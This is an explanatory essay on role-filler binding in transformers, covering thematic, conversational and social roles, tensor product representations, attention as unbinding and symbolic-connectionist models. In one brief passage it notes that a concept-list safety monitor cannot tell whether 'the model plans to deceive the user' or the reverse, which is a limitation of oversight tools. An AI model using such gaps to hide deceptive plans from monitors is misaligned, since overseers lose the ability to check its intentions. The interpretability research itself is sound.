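# Role-filler binding as a possible shared mechanism for thematic, conversational and social roles in transformers

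## Roles, fillers and what "the same mechanism" could mean

Role-filler binding is the representation of which thing occupies which place in a structure. Linguists and cognitive scientists use the idea to explain how people keep track of who did what to whom, and researchers have since applied it to the transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. Even a short exchange can require a model to track several roles at once. Suppose a court has instructed an AI assistant to answer as a clerk, and a user writes, "The nurse thanked the judge this morning. Should the judge write back?" A sensible answer depends on who thanked whom and on the fact that the user rather than the assistant reported it. It also depends on something a clerk would know, which is that a judge's office limits what she may write to members of the public.

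It is an open question whether a transformer uses one mechanism to track thematic, conversational and social roles. The question is also ambiguous, because "one mechanism" can mean the same form of representation, the same sequence of steps or the same parts of the network, and a model could have any of these without the others.

### Three kinds of role

A role is a place in a structure that different things can occupy, and its filler is whatever occupies it in a given case. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) gives the example of "president" as a role and Bill Clinton as its filler. Binding means representing roles and fillers so that a later step can recover which filler went with which role.

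A thematic role is the part a participant plays in the event a sentence describes. The agent brings the event about, the patient undergoes it, and there are others, such as the instrument. Singh (2024), in *Semantic Roles*, sets out a notation for this that goes back to the philosopher Donald Davidson: posit an event *e*, state its type, and attach the participants to it. For the sentence about the nurse that gives

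thanking(*e*), agent(*e*, nurse), patient(*e*, judge).

A noun's position in a sentence does not determine its role. John is the agent in both "John broke the window" and "The window was broken by John", while the subject of "The rock broke the window" is an instrument. There is also no agreed list of roles. Singh calls the most directly affected participant the theme, while PropBank, a collection of sentences with role labels, numbers the roles separately for each sense of each verb. "The agent" is therefore a linguist's generalization over many verbs, and a network may have learned to divide roles differently.

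A conversational role is the position from which a stretch of text comes: user, assistant or system (the operator's standing instructions). Chat software marks the role with a template that puts short fixed strings around each message. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) isolate this kind of role by putting the same text into an Assistant, a User or a System message, so that only the source assigned by the conversation differs. The model need not have written the Assistant text.

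A social role is a position in society or in a relationship, such as nurse or judge. A person in the text can hold one, and the model can perform one, such as the clerk above. In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) study roles that the model performs, ranging from individuals to institutions.

The same phrase can have a place in all three classifications. "The judge" picks out the patient of the thanking, someone who takes no part in the conversation, and the holder of a public office. To separate the kinds, one changes the exchange a little and looks at what moves:

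| Change to the exchange | Thematic role | Conversational role | Social role |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The judge thanked the nurse" | Judge is now agent, nurse patient | Same | Same |
| "The judge was thanked by the nurse" | Same, though the word order differs | Same | Same |
| The original sentence, in the system message | Same | Text now comes from the system | Same |
| "The nurse thanked the plumber" | Same places, new patient | Same | A trade replaces the office |

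The fillers differ in kind as well. An entity fills a thematic role, a stretch of text fills a conversational one, and the model's own character fills the role of clerk. For people described in the text, a word like "judge" already names a social role, so a model could get the role from the word's meaning without binding anything. If the user had written "Ana is a nurse and Ruth is a judge. Ana thanked Ruth", the model would have to link Ruth to the role of judge and keep that link across two sentences. An experiment on social roles that uses only nouns like "judge" may therefore test word meaning rather than binding.

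### The binding problem

Suppose a network represented a sentence simply by activating the concepts in it, each with its own vector. "The nurse thanked the judge" would become

$v_{\text{nurse}} + v_{\text{thank}} + v_{\text{judge}}$

and so would "The judge thanked the nurse", since the order of addition makes no difference. Nothing later in the network could recover who thanked whom. This is the binding problem in its simplest form. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate it with fruit. A network with separate features for colour and shape has the same features active for a red apple and a green pear as for a green apple and a red pear. Researchers call this the superposition catastrophe, and Frank Rosenblatt described a simple version of it in 1961. Greff and colleagues trace the trouble to routing: in an ordinary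 network the architecture and the trained weights largely fix where information flows, whereas a binding has to be made afresh for each input.

*Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* discusses the linguist Ray Jackendoff's sentence "The little star's beside a big star", whose structure involves orders of magnitude more bindings than the usual example of a red square and a blue circle.

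The problem affects tools that inspect current models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, a technique that turns a model's internal state into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say. The paper acknowledges that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows which concepts are present but not how they are related. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Bag of Concepts?* that a safety monitor would therefore get the same list for "the model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model".

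Any solution has to make nurse-as-agent different from nurse-as-patient. If $b(f, r)$ stands for whatever pattern encodes filler $f$ in role $r$, the two sentences become

$b(\text{nurse}, \text{agent}) + b(\text{judge}, \text{patient})$

$b(\text{judge}, \text{agent}) + b(\text{nurse}, \text{patient})$

and these sums can differ, provided that $b$ really combines its two arguments. If $b$ merely added a role vector to a filler vector, both sums would contain the same four terms and the ambiguity would return. The classical choice for $b$ is the tensor product, which multiplies the two vectors. A transformer might do something else, for instance attach a common abstract tag (a binding identifier) to things that belong together.

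### Inside a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. At the first layer, this vector encodes little more than the token's identity. Each layer adds its output to the vector, and the model uses the final vector at each position to predict the next token.

Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. MLP blocks (small feed-forward networks) work on one position at a time. Attention heads move information between positions, so if the vector at "judge" contains anything about thanking, an attention head moved it there. At the current position $i$, a head computes a query vector $q_i$, and at every position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ measures how well the query and key match. The head rescales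 these scores into weights that add up to one, takes the weighted sum of the values, and adds a linear transformation of that sum to the residual stream at $i$. The network's parameters are fixed, but the attention pattern depends on the input. This gives a transformer some of the flexible routing to whose absence Greff and colleagues attribute the binding problem.

Information moves only forward through the text. The vector at "nurse" cannot contain the fact that she thanked a judge, because the verb comes later. The model has to store the pairing at a later position, such as "judge" or the full stop, or work it out when the question arrives. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses the same limit to explain why a model needs an extra step to answer "Who loves tea?" after reading "Tim loves tea". No attention head can copy "tea" back to the position of "Tim".

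Researchers use three main methods to find out what information these vectors contain. One is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. Dawlah and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a noun such as "doctor" was agent or patient. Using the residual stream at the last token of the sentence, the probes were right 97.5 to 98.9 percent of the time in three models, where chance is 50 percent. This accuracy shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it. The probes may also have learned something narrower than "agent". When Dawlah and colleagues trained on some noun pairs and tested on another, accuracy at the same position fell to 28 percent. They attribute this below-chance score to the probing setup, but accuracy on new pairs was still only 59 to 64 percent at the noun's own position.

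An interchange intervention gives causal evidence about which activations affect a model's answer. Researchers run the model on "The nurse thanked the judge" and on "The judge thanked the nurse", each followed by "Who received the thanks?", and copy part of the activations from one run into the other. If the answer flips, the copied part affects it. However, if the activations are copied late in the computation, the answer may flip only because they already contain the finished answer.

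Steering adds a vector to the activations instead of copying them from another run. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models a few facts and an instruction to report one of them. They subtracted the average activation under one instruction from the average under another and added the difference at an early layer. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B then reported the fact requested by the other instruction, although the written instruction had not changed. The analogous tool for a role is a role vector, a direction computed from a model's responses while it performs that role.

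### Same format, same procedure, same components

The *same format* claim is that thematic, conversational and social roles all take the form of role-filler pairs. Nearly any fact can be written as such a pair, so the claim is informative only as a claim about vectors. *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles* (2021) gives an example from neuroscience, the hypothesis that the brain encodes "cat as agent, dog as patient" as the sum of two patterns, one for each bound pair.

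The *same procedure* claim is that the model stores and retrieves role-filler pairs by the same steps for all three kinds of role. A common format does not imply this, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues show that models use several procedures even within a single kind of task. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model could retrieve the name using the position of the pie clause, using the word "pie" itself, or by following a pointer, retrieved earlier, that leads directly to "Ann". All nine models they studied mix these methods. In gemma-2-2b-it, with twenty groups of entities to keep apart, the positional method dominated at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20 percent of behaviour in the middle. If one task already involves three procedures, a single procedure for thematic, conversational and social roles would be surprising, though all three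 could still share the same mixture.

The claim of *same components* is that the same attention heads or activation directions bind fillers to all three kinds of role. This claim matters most in practice because it predicts that an edit aimed at one kind of role will disturb the others. An experiment by Li and colleagues illustrates this kind of evidence. At each layer of six models, they found the eight directions along which the model's own message differed most from the same text in a user message. They then replaced the values along those directions in the model's own message with those from the user message. When asked who wrote the message, the edited models said "you" at most 7 percent of the time, but they still gave the last number in the message correctly at least 93 percent of the time. This suggests that the mark of the source is separate from the content. It does not quite show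 that the mark is separate from thematic binding, since none of the tasks tested who did what to whom. Researchers could test this by making the same edit to a message about the nurse and the judge and asking who thanked whom.

Two kinds of role can share a format without sharing components. A model could reserve one block of coordinates in the residual stream for pairs like judge–patient and another for pairs like message–user, with a different attention head reading each block. Both blocks would hold role-filler pairs, perhaps even in the same code, but deleting one head would leave the other kind of role intact. *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles* discusses a similar case in the brain, within thematic roles alone. The brain regions from which researchers could decode each role did not overlap. This finding is compatible with the hypothesis of summed patterns, but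 the paper calls it "superposition of a somewhat uninteresting kind".

The same heads can also work in different ways. In Mohapatra and Bassett's steering experiment, the same heads responded to different facts after the edit and influenced later components differently. Finding that two tasks use the same head therefore does not show that it does the same thing in both.

A general behaviour can also arise without shared components. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines models' tendency to reuse material from the prompt across different relations. Separate sets of heads for each relation could have produced this, but the searches found a core that transferred across relations. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports more mixed results. Two styles of prompt for the same task shared on average 73 percent of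 one type of task-related head, while unrelated tasks often used different ones.

How much overlap should count as a shared mechanism depends on the size of the components being compared. *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) traces thematic roles to circuits (small sets of components responsible for a behaviour) in which at most 28 nodes account for 89 to 94 percent of the measured effect. But these nodes might also matter for everything else the model does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) gives good reason for this concern. It extracts circuits for six tasks, from addition to science questions, in five models. When the components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, disabling another task's circuit reduced performance nearly as much as disabling the task's own, with a difference of 0.7 or 5.4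 percentage points depending on the extraction method. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but they varied greatly between examples. The extraction method also affected which components were found. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of components, circuits from two methods for the same task overlapped at 0.23, while circuits from one of those methods for two different tasks overlapped at 0.56.

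If a study found that thematic and conversational roles depend on many of the same heads, that would be close to what one expects of any two tasks. The overlap would have to be larger than the overlap with an unrelated task, measured by the same method and at a stated level of detail. Even then, it might come from the form of the answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own comparison. Both of its tasks end in "yes" or "no", so shared processing of the answer could be mistaken for shared processing of the evidence. Similarly, "Who thanked the judge?" and "Who wrote this message?" are both answered by naming someone, so heads that merely write out the name would show up in both.

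## Binding by tensor product

The tensor product representation is the most fully developed candidate for a format that thematic, conversational and social roles might share. Paul Smolensky proposed it in 1990 as a way for a neural network to represent symbolic structure in vectors. Two papers from August 2026 argue that language models have come to use something like it, although nobody designed them to.

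### Why addition loses the pairing

Adding role vectors to noun vectors does not solve the binding problem, because "The nurse thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the nurse" produce sums of the same four vectors. For example, if nurse is (1, 0), judge is (0, 1), agent is (1, 0) and patient is (0.8, 0.6), both sentences sum to (2.8, 1.6). The two sums would also be equal with longer vectors.

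Adding role and filler vectors mixes up the pairs only when a single vector has to hold more than one pair. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so it could add "agent" at one position and "patient" at another without confusing them. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to copy or rearrange strings of letters, a task in which each vector needed to hold only one letter and its place. To make one vector carry the whole string, they built a variant whose output stage could read only the first position. This could work because information in these models, unlike in a language model, could also flow from later positions to earlier ones. In a language model, a single vector is most likely to have to hold several pairs at the full stop, the first position at which the model has processed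 the whole sentence.

Addition could also work if every combination had its own vector, with unrelated vectors for nurse-as-agent and nurse-as-patient. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, object that a model of English would need an impractically large number of such vectors, and that the scheme leaves out how the combinations are related. A network trained on text where plumbers appear only as patients would have no vector for plumber-as-agent. But this lookup table still distinguishes the two sentences, so evidence for tensor products has to rule it out.

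### Binding and unbinding

Smolensky's construction builds the code for each pair out of its parts. The outer product of a filler vector $f$ and a role vector $r$, written $f r^\top$, is a table of numbers whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $f_i r_j$. Binding a filler to a role means taking this product, and the code for a sentence is the sum of its products. For "The nurse thanked the judge", leaving the verb aside, the vectors given earlier yield

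$E = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\0.8 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}$

and for "The judge thanked the nurse"

$E' = \begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.6\\1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$

The tables differ, so they preserve the pairing of nouns with roles. They are easy to read only because the noun vectors are so simple that the top row is the nurse's role vector and the bottom row is the judge's. With other noun vectors, each entry would mix the two pairs, and one would need a procedure to recover the nouns.

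That procedure is unbinding. To find the agent, one multiplies the table by a vector $u_{\text{agent}}$ whose dot product with the agent vector is 1 and whose dot product with the patient vector is 0. Here $u_{\text{agent}} = (1, -\tfrac{4}{3})$ does the job:

$E\,u_{\text{agent}} = (1,\; 0.8 - 0.8) = (1, 0)$

which is the nurse. The same vector applied to $E'$ gives (0, 1), the judge. It works because $(f r^\top)u = f\,(r \cdot u)$, so every filler comes back multiplied by the match between its role and $u$. Multiplying $E$ by the agent vector itself would give (1, 0.8), the nurse plus four fifths of the judge, since the two role vectors overlap.

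Exact unbinding vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. In the simplest case, as Greff and colleagues note, each role vector has a single 1, in a different position for each role, and zeros elsewhere. The tensor product then reduces to separate slots, one per role.

Tensor product binding does not determine what the roles are, so the same string of letters can have several codes. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) defines a structure as a set of filler/role pairs and gives two ways of dividing a string into them. A letter's role can be its position counted from the left, or it can be the property of standing between two particular neighbours. In the second case, the role is itself a bound structure made from the vectors of the two neighbours, and the string's code is a three-dimensional block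 of numbers instead of a table.

*Learning to See Analogies* points out another drawback, which is that the table is much larger than the vectors that went into it. A filler with 256 entries and a role with 100 make a table of 25,600. Proponents of symbolic-connectionist models object instead that the product ties a filler's code to the role it happens to occupy.

### Sentences that look alike but unbind correctly

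The tensor product also predicts how similar a sentence is to its role-reversed twin. To compare two tables, multiply matching entries and add up the results. For single pairs this gives

$(f r^\top)\cdot(g s^\top) = (f \cdot g)(r \cdot s)$

so the similarity of two pairs is the similarity of their fillers times that of their roles. Comparing $E$ with $E'$ produces four such terms. If the filler vectors have length one and are at right angles, the terms that compare nurse with judge vanish. The nurse-with-nurse and judge-with-judge terms remain, and each equals the dot product of the two role vectors. If the role vectors also have length one, each table has length $\sqrt{2}$, and therefore

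$\cos(E, E') = \dfrac{2\,(r_{\text{agent}} \cdot r_{\text{patient}})}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = r_{\text{agent}} \cdot r_{\text{patient}}$

In the example this cosine, $c$, is 0.8. At 0.99 the two sentences would look nearly identical, but unbinding would still return the right noun in each. A higher cosine does make unbinding more sensitive to noise. The shortest unbinding vector has length $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$, so it magnifies noise about 1.7 times at 0.8 and about 7 times at 0.99.

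Shared content raises the similarity further. If the verb is added to the sum as a third filler, orthogonal to both nouns and in the same role in both sentences, the cosine becomes $(1+2c)/3$, which is one third even when the agent and patient vectors are orthogonal. A high similarity between a sentence and its role-swapped twin is therefore poor evidence that a model fails to represent who did what to whom. This matters when comparing human and model similarity judgements.

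### Attention read as unbinding

A transformer's attention step contains a formula of the same shape. Leave out the softmax, the rescaling that turns match scores into weights, and a head's output for a query $q$ is the sum of the values $v_j$, each multiplied by its score $k_j \cdot q$. The query is common to every term, so it can come outside the sum:

$\sum_j v_j\,(k_j \cdot q) = \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^\top\Big)\,q$

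This simplified version is called linear attention. The bracketed term is a tensor product representation with values as fillers and keys as roles, and multiplying it by $q$ has the form of unbinding. If one position has "nurse" as its value and "agent" as its key, and another has "judge" as its value and "patient" as its key, the bracketed term is the table $E$. A query of $(1, -\tfrac{4}{3})$ then retrieves only "nurse".

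Softmax attention takes the exponential of each score before dividing by the total, so the query can no longer be factored out of the sum. No fixed table can stand in for the context, and the head has to compare its query with every key. But the query no longer has to cancel the unwanted role exactly. A query of (50, 0), which points along the agent key, scores 50 against that key and 40 against the patient key. Linear attention would return a blend with a large share of judge, while softmax, without the usual scaling of the scores, gives nurse more than 99.99 percent of the weight.

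Softmax weights also have to add up to one, so an attention head always returns some mixture of the values present, even if nobody used an instrument. Unbinding the instrument role from a tensor product gives zero in that case.

*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) uses this resemblance to build a general account of the transformer, in which queries and keys define roles, values supply fillers, and the residual stream holds a sum of many bound pairs. Dhayalkar expects the account to hold best where keys are nearly orthogonal and each head attends to few positions. Where heads serve several functions at once or spread their attention widely, Dhayalkar expects the pairs to interfere and suggests that this is why models confuse variables. The paper is a conceptual synthesis, so these remain predictions.

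Calling the keys "roles" is an interpretation. The outer product does not mark either vector as the role, so a head could instead use "nurse" as the key and "agent" as the value to answer "What part did the nurse play?" A key might also encode a word's position or the word itself. Attention pairs a key with a value only because the model computes both from the same token position. If the vector at "judge" already encodes that the judge is the patient, the head is retrieving a binding that an earlier step made.

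### Fitting the code to trained networks

Zhang and McCoy leave aside how a network computes its hidden states and ask whether the states have tensor product form. Their tool, the Tensor Product Encoder, approximates a hidden state $h$ as

$h \approx W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i r_i^\top\Big) + b$

where vec writes the table out as one long vector, $W$ is a matrix that maps it to the size of the hidden state, and $b$ is a constant. The researchers specify which filler is in which role in every input. Training then adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ until the output is as close as possible to the states of the network under study, which itself stays unchanged.

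Zhang and McCoy started with small recurrent networks, which read a sequence item by item into a single vector. The networks copied or reversed sequences of six numbers, and the encoder took the numbers as fillers and their positions as roles. Averaged over six combinations of network and task, the encoder reproduced 94 percent of the variation in the real states (an R-squared of 0.94). They also replaced the real state with the encoder's approximation and let the network continue, and it produced the correct sequence 99.97 percent of the time. For one network that reversed sequences, every output was correct even though R-squared was only 0.83.

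For transformers, Zhang and McCoy used 29,645 sentences such as "the linguist will see the student", made from 77 occupations and five verbs, with subject, verb and object as the roles. R-squared was 0.90 to 0.94 for three embedding models, which are built to turn a text into a single vector. It was 0.64 to 0.74 for three language models, using the final-layer vector at the full stop. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models score lower because their full-stop vectors were not optimized to represent sentences. That may be so, but 26% to 36% of the variation remains unexplained.

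The more original part of the paper derives familiar interpretability methods, such as the linear probe, from the fitted encoder. If the hidden state has tensor product form, one can find the subject by undoing $W$, unbinding the subject role and comparing the result with each noun's filler vector. These steps are all linear, so they combine into a single probe that needs no training of its own. On Qwen3-8B, this probe identified the subject 99.7 percent of the time, against 99.9 percent for a trained one. On the embedding model ModernBERT, the gap was wider, at 89.6 against 99.3 percent. In the experiments with numbers, the table had 4,096 entries and most of the hidden states had only 256, so $W$ had no exact inverse. Zhang and McCoy use an approximate inverse and offer no principled explanation of why it works as well as it does.

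With tensor product binding, analogies can be computed by subtracting sentence vectors. Subtracting the vector for "the doctor will see the patient" from the vector for "the lawyer will see the patient" cancels the verb, the object and the constant, leaving the difference between lawyer and doctor in the subject role. Adding this difference to the vector for "the doctor will help the student" should give the vector for "the lawyer will help the student".

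Activation patching, an interchange intervention on chosen activations, works on the same principle. Zhang and McCoy gave models the text "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and tried to change the next word from "actor" to "linguist". The usual method copies activations from a run on the same text with "linguist" in place of "actor". If the activations are tensor products, the two runs should differ only in the noun bound to the subject role, and the encoder can supply that difference without a second run. In each of three language models, the effects of the two methods across layers and token positions correlated at 0.9998 or higher.

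### What a good fit proves

These derivations support tensor products less than they seem to, because the lookup table would pass the same tests. The subtraction in the analogies works whenever the hidden state is a sum with one term for each word in its slot, even if the terms for nurse-as-subject and nurse-as-object have nothing in common. The same is true of patching, and a probe for the subject could recognize 77 unrelated subject vectors.

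The fitted encoder can act as a lookup table, with $W$ sending each filler-role pair to its own vector. McCoy and colleagues point out that this is possible whenever the filler vectors have at least as many entries as there are fillers and the role vectors have at least as many as there are roles. Zhang and McCoy's vectors meet both conditions, with at least 128 entries per filler vector for 82 fillers and four entries per role vector for three roles. A high R-squared under these conditions shows that the state is close to a sum of separate contributions, but not that the network builds each contribution from a reusable filler and a reusable role.

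A better test withholds some pairs from the fitting and checks whether the encoder predicts them. Zhang and McCoy kept seven nouns out of the subject slot and seven others out of the object slot, then tested sentences with those nouns in the slots they had been kept out of. Average R-squared for the embedding models fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. This is evidence for binding, but this version of the test was easy because all but 245 of the 5,145 sentences had only one noun in an unfamiliar slot. They report this test for the embedding models and the recurrent networks, but not for the language models.

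A good fit also doesn't show which binding operation the network uses. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) tried two operations that produce a vector no larger than their inputs. One multiplies the vectors entry by entry, and the other, circular convolution, mixes the products of their entries. With vectors of 20 entries, the tensor product worked but neither of these did. With 60 entries, entry-by-entry multiplication did roughly as well as the tensor product. McCoy and colleagues explain that this is expected because all the major schemes of this type are special cases of a tensor product followed by a linear map. They therefore commit only to what the schemes share, which is multiplication to bind and addition to combine.

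The most serious limitation for thematic roles is that the researcher supplies the role labels. Every sentence in Zhang and McCoy's set is active and has the same word order, so the first noun is always the subject and the subject is always the one who sees, helps or visits. If they had called their roles "first noun" and "second noun", or "agent" and "patient", every number in the paper would be the same. Other sentence forms would pull the labels apart:

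| Sentence | First noun | Subject of the verb | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse will thank the judge | nurse | nurse | nurse |
| The judge will be thanked by the nurse | judge | judge | nurse |
| It is the judge that the nurse will thank | judge | nurse | nurse |

An encoder fitted to a mixture of all three forms could use only one of these labellings at a time, and how well it fits would be some evidence of which one the model uses.

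### Rival roles and targeted edits

McCoy and colleagues make the strongest case that tensor product structure is really present. They use essentially the same encoder, which they call DISCOVER, but they compare rival sets of roles and show that the method can fail. For recurrent networks that reversed strings of letters, roles that recorded each letter's position from both ends gave a nearly perfect approximation. Roles that recorded only the position from the left gave a poor approximation, as did a single role shared by all letters. The single role fitted reasonably well when the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, because their original order did not matter.

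Their results on the full stop are a reason to be cautious about the word "subject" in Zhang and McCoy's fits. They took full-stop vectors from seven language models, using sentences with varied syntax, including passives and relative clauses, and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from each vector. When they fed the decoder DISCOVER's approximations, those based on linear position allowed much better reconstructions than those based on syntactic position, even after they retrained the decoder to write out a syntactic tree. At the full stop, these models seem to encode words mainly by their linear position.

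In GPT-OSS-20b, McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors for the variable part of the input, in every layer, with tensor product approximations. With the best set of roles, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal level on each task, which included arithmetic, syllogisms, code execution and three kinds of sentence rewriting. These roles were specific to each task, for instance "adjective modifying the object", and each token's vector contained role-filler pairs for that token and all the preceding words.

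They also edited individual pairs. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" bound to the object's adjective slot and added "polite" bound to the subject's. The model's task was to put the sentence into the present tense, and it usually answered as if the economists, not the tourists, were polite. Edits that moved adjectives succeeded 98 percent of the time, and the average over 31 types of edit across the six tasks was 90.3 percent. When they changed only the word's own vector, replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mostly at its own position and spreads information about its role across later positions.

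McCoy and colleagues also tested whether such edits only change a word's linear position. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", transferring "popular" to the librarian moves it from fifth to eighth place. The same transfer in "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" also moves it from fifth to eighth place, but between different syntactic positions. They applied the edit designed for one sentence to the other. If only linear position mattered, the swapped edits should have worked as well as the matching ones. Matching edits succeeded at least 94 percent of the time in eight comparisons. Swapped edits succeeded at most 7 percent of the time in five of the comparisons, but the highest rate, in a comparison involving relative clauses, was 61 percent. The edits clearly depend on syntactic structure, and perhaps partly on word order.

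McCoy and colleagues also ran the test with withheld pairs on language models, and the results confirmed the worry about lookup tables. On full-stop vectors from three models, with five withheld pairs in each example, DISCOVER in its ordinary form got nothing right. With a penalty term added to its training, it got 86 to 90 percent right on the examples used to tune the penalty. On GPT-OSS, it did much better than chance on every task except arithmetic. It failed the same test, as it should, on artificial networks that they had built without systematic binding. These results are the best available evidence that the models combine reusable fillers with reusable roles.

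However, it comes from fixed sentence templates, which help withhold a noun-slot pair cleanly. If the model partly encodes words by linear position, a noun withheld from the subject slot may still appear at the same linear position in another slot, which gives the encoder a hint about the missing pair. Preventing this requires sentences in which all descriptions of a word's position coincide. No single data set can both withhold a pair cleanly and show which description the model uses, because the second goal requires sentences in which the descriptions differ.

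None of these experiments isolates thematic roles. The sentences that GPT-OSS rewrote were all active, and the agent was always the subject. The full-stop experiment included passives, but it had only positional and syntactic labels, with none for agent and patient. The swapped edits separate syntax from word order, but they don't separate subject from agent.

The successes are also weak evidence on whether different kinds of role share a mechanism. A tensor product fits the numbers in a sum, the letters in a Python list and the nouns in a sentence, but McCoy and colleagues fitted a new set of vectors for each task. A successful fit to user and assistant messages would show only a common format. A stronger test would be to fit the vectors on one kind of role and use them to predict hidden states for another. It is unclear how to fit vectors for conversational roles, because the filler is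 a whole stretch of text and both papers use single words and symbols.

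## Binding in symbolic-connectionist models

As an alternative to the tensor product, psychologists have developed models in which the code for "nurse" stays the same whatever her role. Most of these models bind "nurse" to "agent" by activating the units for both at the same time. Keith Holyoak and John Hummel call the approach symbolic connectionism because its goal is to run a system of symbols on a neural network.

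### The demand for systematic structure

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They took this systematicity to show that thoughts are composed of reusable parts. A network that learns responses to particular inputs could correctly process one sentence but fail on its reversal. They added that a systematic network would simply implement a traditional symbolic system, so psychologists would seem to gain nothing by building it.

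Holyoak and Hummel (2000), in *The Proper Treatment of Symbols in a Connectionist Architecture*, agree that models of cognition must be systematic. They illustrate this requirement with a failure of the Story Gestalt model, which Mark St. John trained on a million short texts about people who decide to go somewhere and then drive there. After reading that George had decided to go to the airport, the model typically had him drive to the restaurant or the beach, the destinations in its training examples. It had not learned that whatever fills the destination role in the first sentence also fills it in the second.

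Holyoak and Hummel conclude that no amount of training will produce fully general rules in a network that cannot bind values to variables. They attribute this limit to the lack of explicit role-filler representations, not to the training algorithm, which leaves open whether training could produce such representations. McCoy and colleagues' tests with withheld pairs suggest that training can, at least for familiar words in simple sentences.

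Symbolic-connectionist modelers answer the charge of "mere implementation" by arguing that the implementation helps explain the limits of human memory. A symbolic program can keep bindings separate without extra work, so a programmer who wants to imitate those limits has to add them by hand. A neural network has to do work to keep one role-filler pair separate from another, so a limit on how many pairs it can hold at once follows from the way it binds.

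### Binding by synchronous firing

Shastri and Ajjanagadde (1990), in *From Simple Associations to Systematic Reasoning*, developed a binding scheme for rapid everyday inference. Their network has a node for each entity and a node for each role of each predicate. All active nodes fire once per cycle. The network represents "John gave Mary Book1" by firing the giver node at the same point in the cycle as the John node, the recipient node with the Mary node, and the given-object node with the Book1 node.

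Rules are encoded as connections between role nodes. For the rule "whoever receives a thing owns it", the recipient node is connected to the owner node, and the given-object node to the owned-object node. If Mary is given a book, then one cycle later the owner node fires in time with the node for Mary, and the owned-object node with the node for the book. The network has then inferred that Mary owns the book. The time an inference takes depends on the number of steps in the chain, not on the number of rules in the network.

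Shastri and Ajjanagadde suggest a cycle of about 10 milliseconds and a pulse of about 1 millisecond. This leaves room for ten entities, or about seven allowing for noise. The limit applies to entities rather than bindings, because any number of roles can fire in Mary's time slot. The basic version also cannot hold two temporary facts about the same predicate, such as "John gave Mary a book" and "Mary gave Ann a pen", because it has only one giver node.

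### The nurse and the judge in LISA

Giving every role its own node also hides the similarity between roles, so the node for thanking is no more similar to the node for praising than to the one for selling. In *Distributed Representations of Structure*, Hummel and Holyoak (1997) aimed to capture both structure and similarity with LISA (Learning and Inference with Schemas and Analogies), a model of how people retrieve and use analogies. LISA represents the meaning of roles and objects by patterns over a shared set of feature units.

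For "The nurse thanked the judge", LISA has one unit for the whole proposition and, below it, one unit for each pair: nurse-as-thanker and judge-as-thanked. Each pair unit connects to a role unit and an object unit. These connect in turn to feature units, such as "human" and "adult" for the nurse and "actor" for the thanker. The sentence then unfolds as follows:

1. The proposition unit becomes active and excites both pair units.
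2. The pair units inhibit each other, and random noise tips the balance. Suppose nurse-as-thanker becomes active and silences the other.
3. It excites the thanker and nurse units, which activate their features together.
4. After a short time, an inhibitory unit attached to nurse-as-thanker shuts it off.
5. Judge-as-thanked is now free to become active, and the features of "thanked" and "judge" fire together.
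6. The two pairs continue to alternate for as long as the proposition unit stays active.

The reversed sentence uses the same role, object and feature units in different combinations:

| Time slot | "The nurse thanked the judge" | "The judge thanked the nurse" |
|---|---|---|
| One | thanker + nurse | thanker + judge |
| Other | thanked + judge | thanked + nurse |

Only the pair units and the proposition unit differ between the two sentences. LISA needs these units for long-term memory because a pattern of timing disappears when the activity stops. It therefore uses a temporary code with reusable parts and a permanent code with a unit for each stored pairing.

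Holyoak and Hummel point out that firing two patterns together amounts to adding their vectors. LISA still preserves the pairing because it adds only one pair per time slot. In a transformer, token positions could serve the same purpose as time slots.

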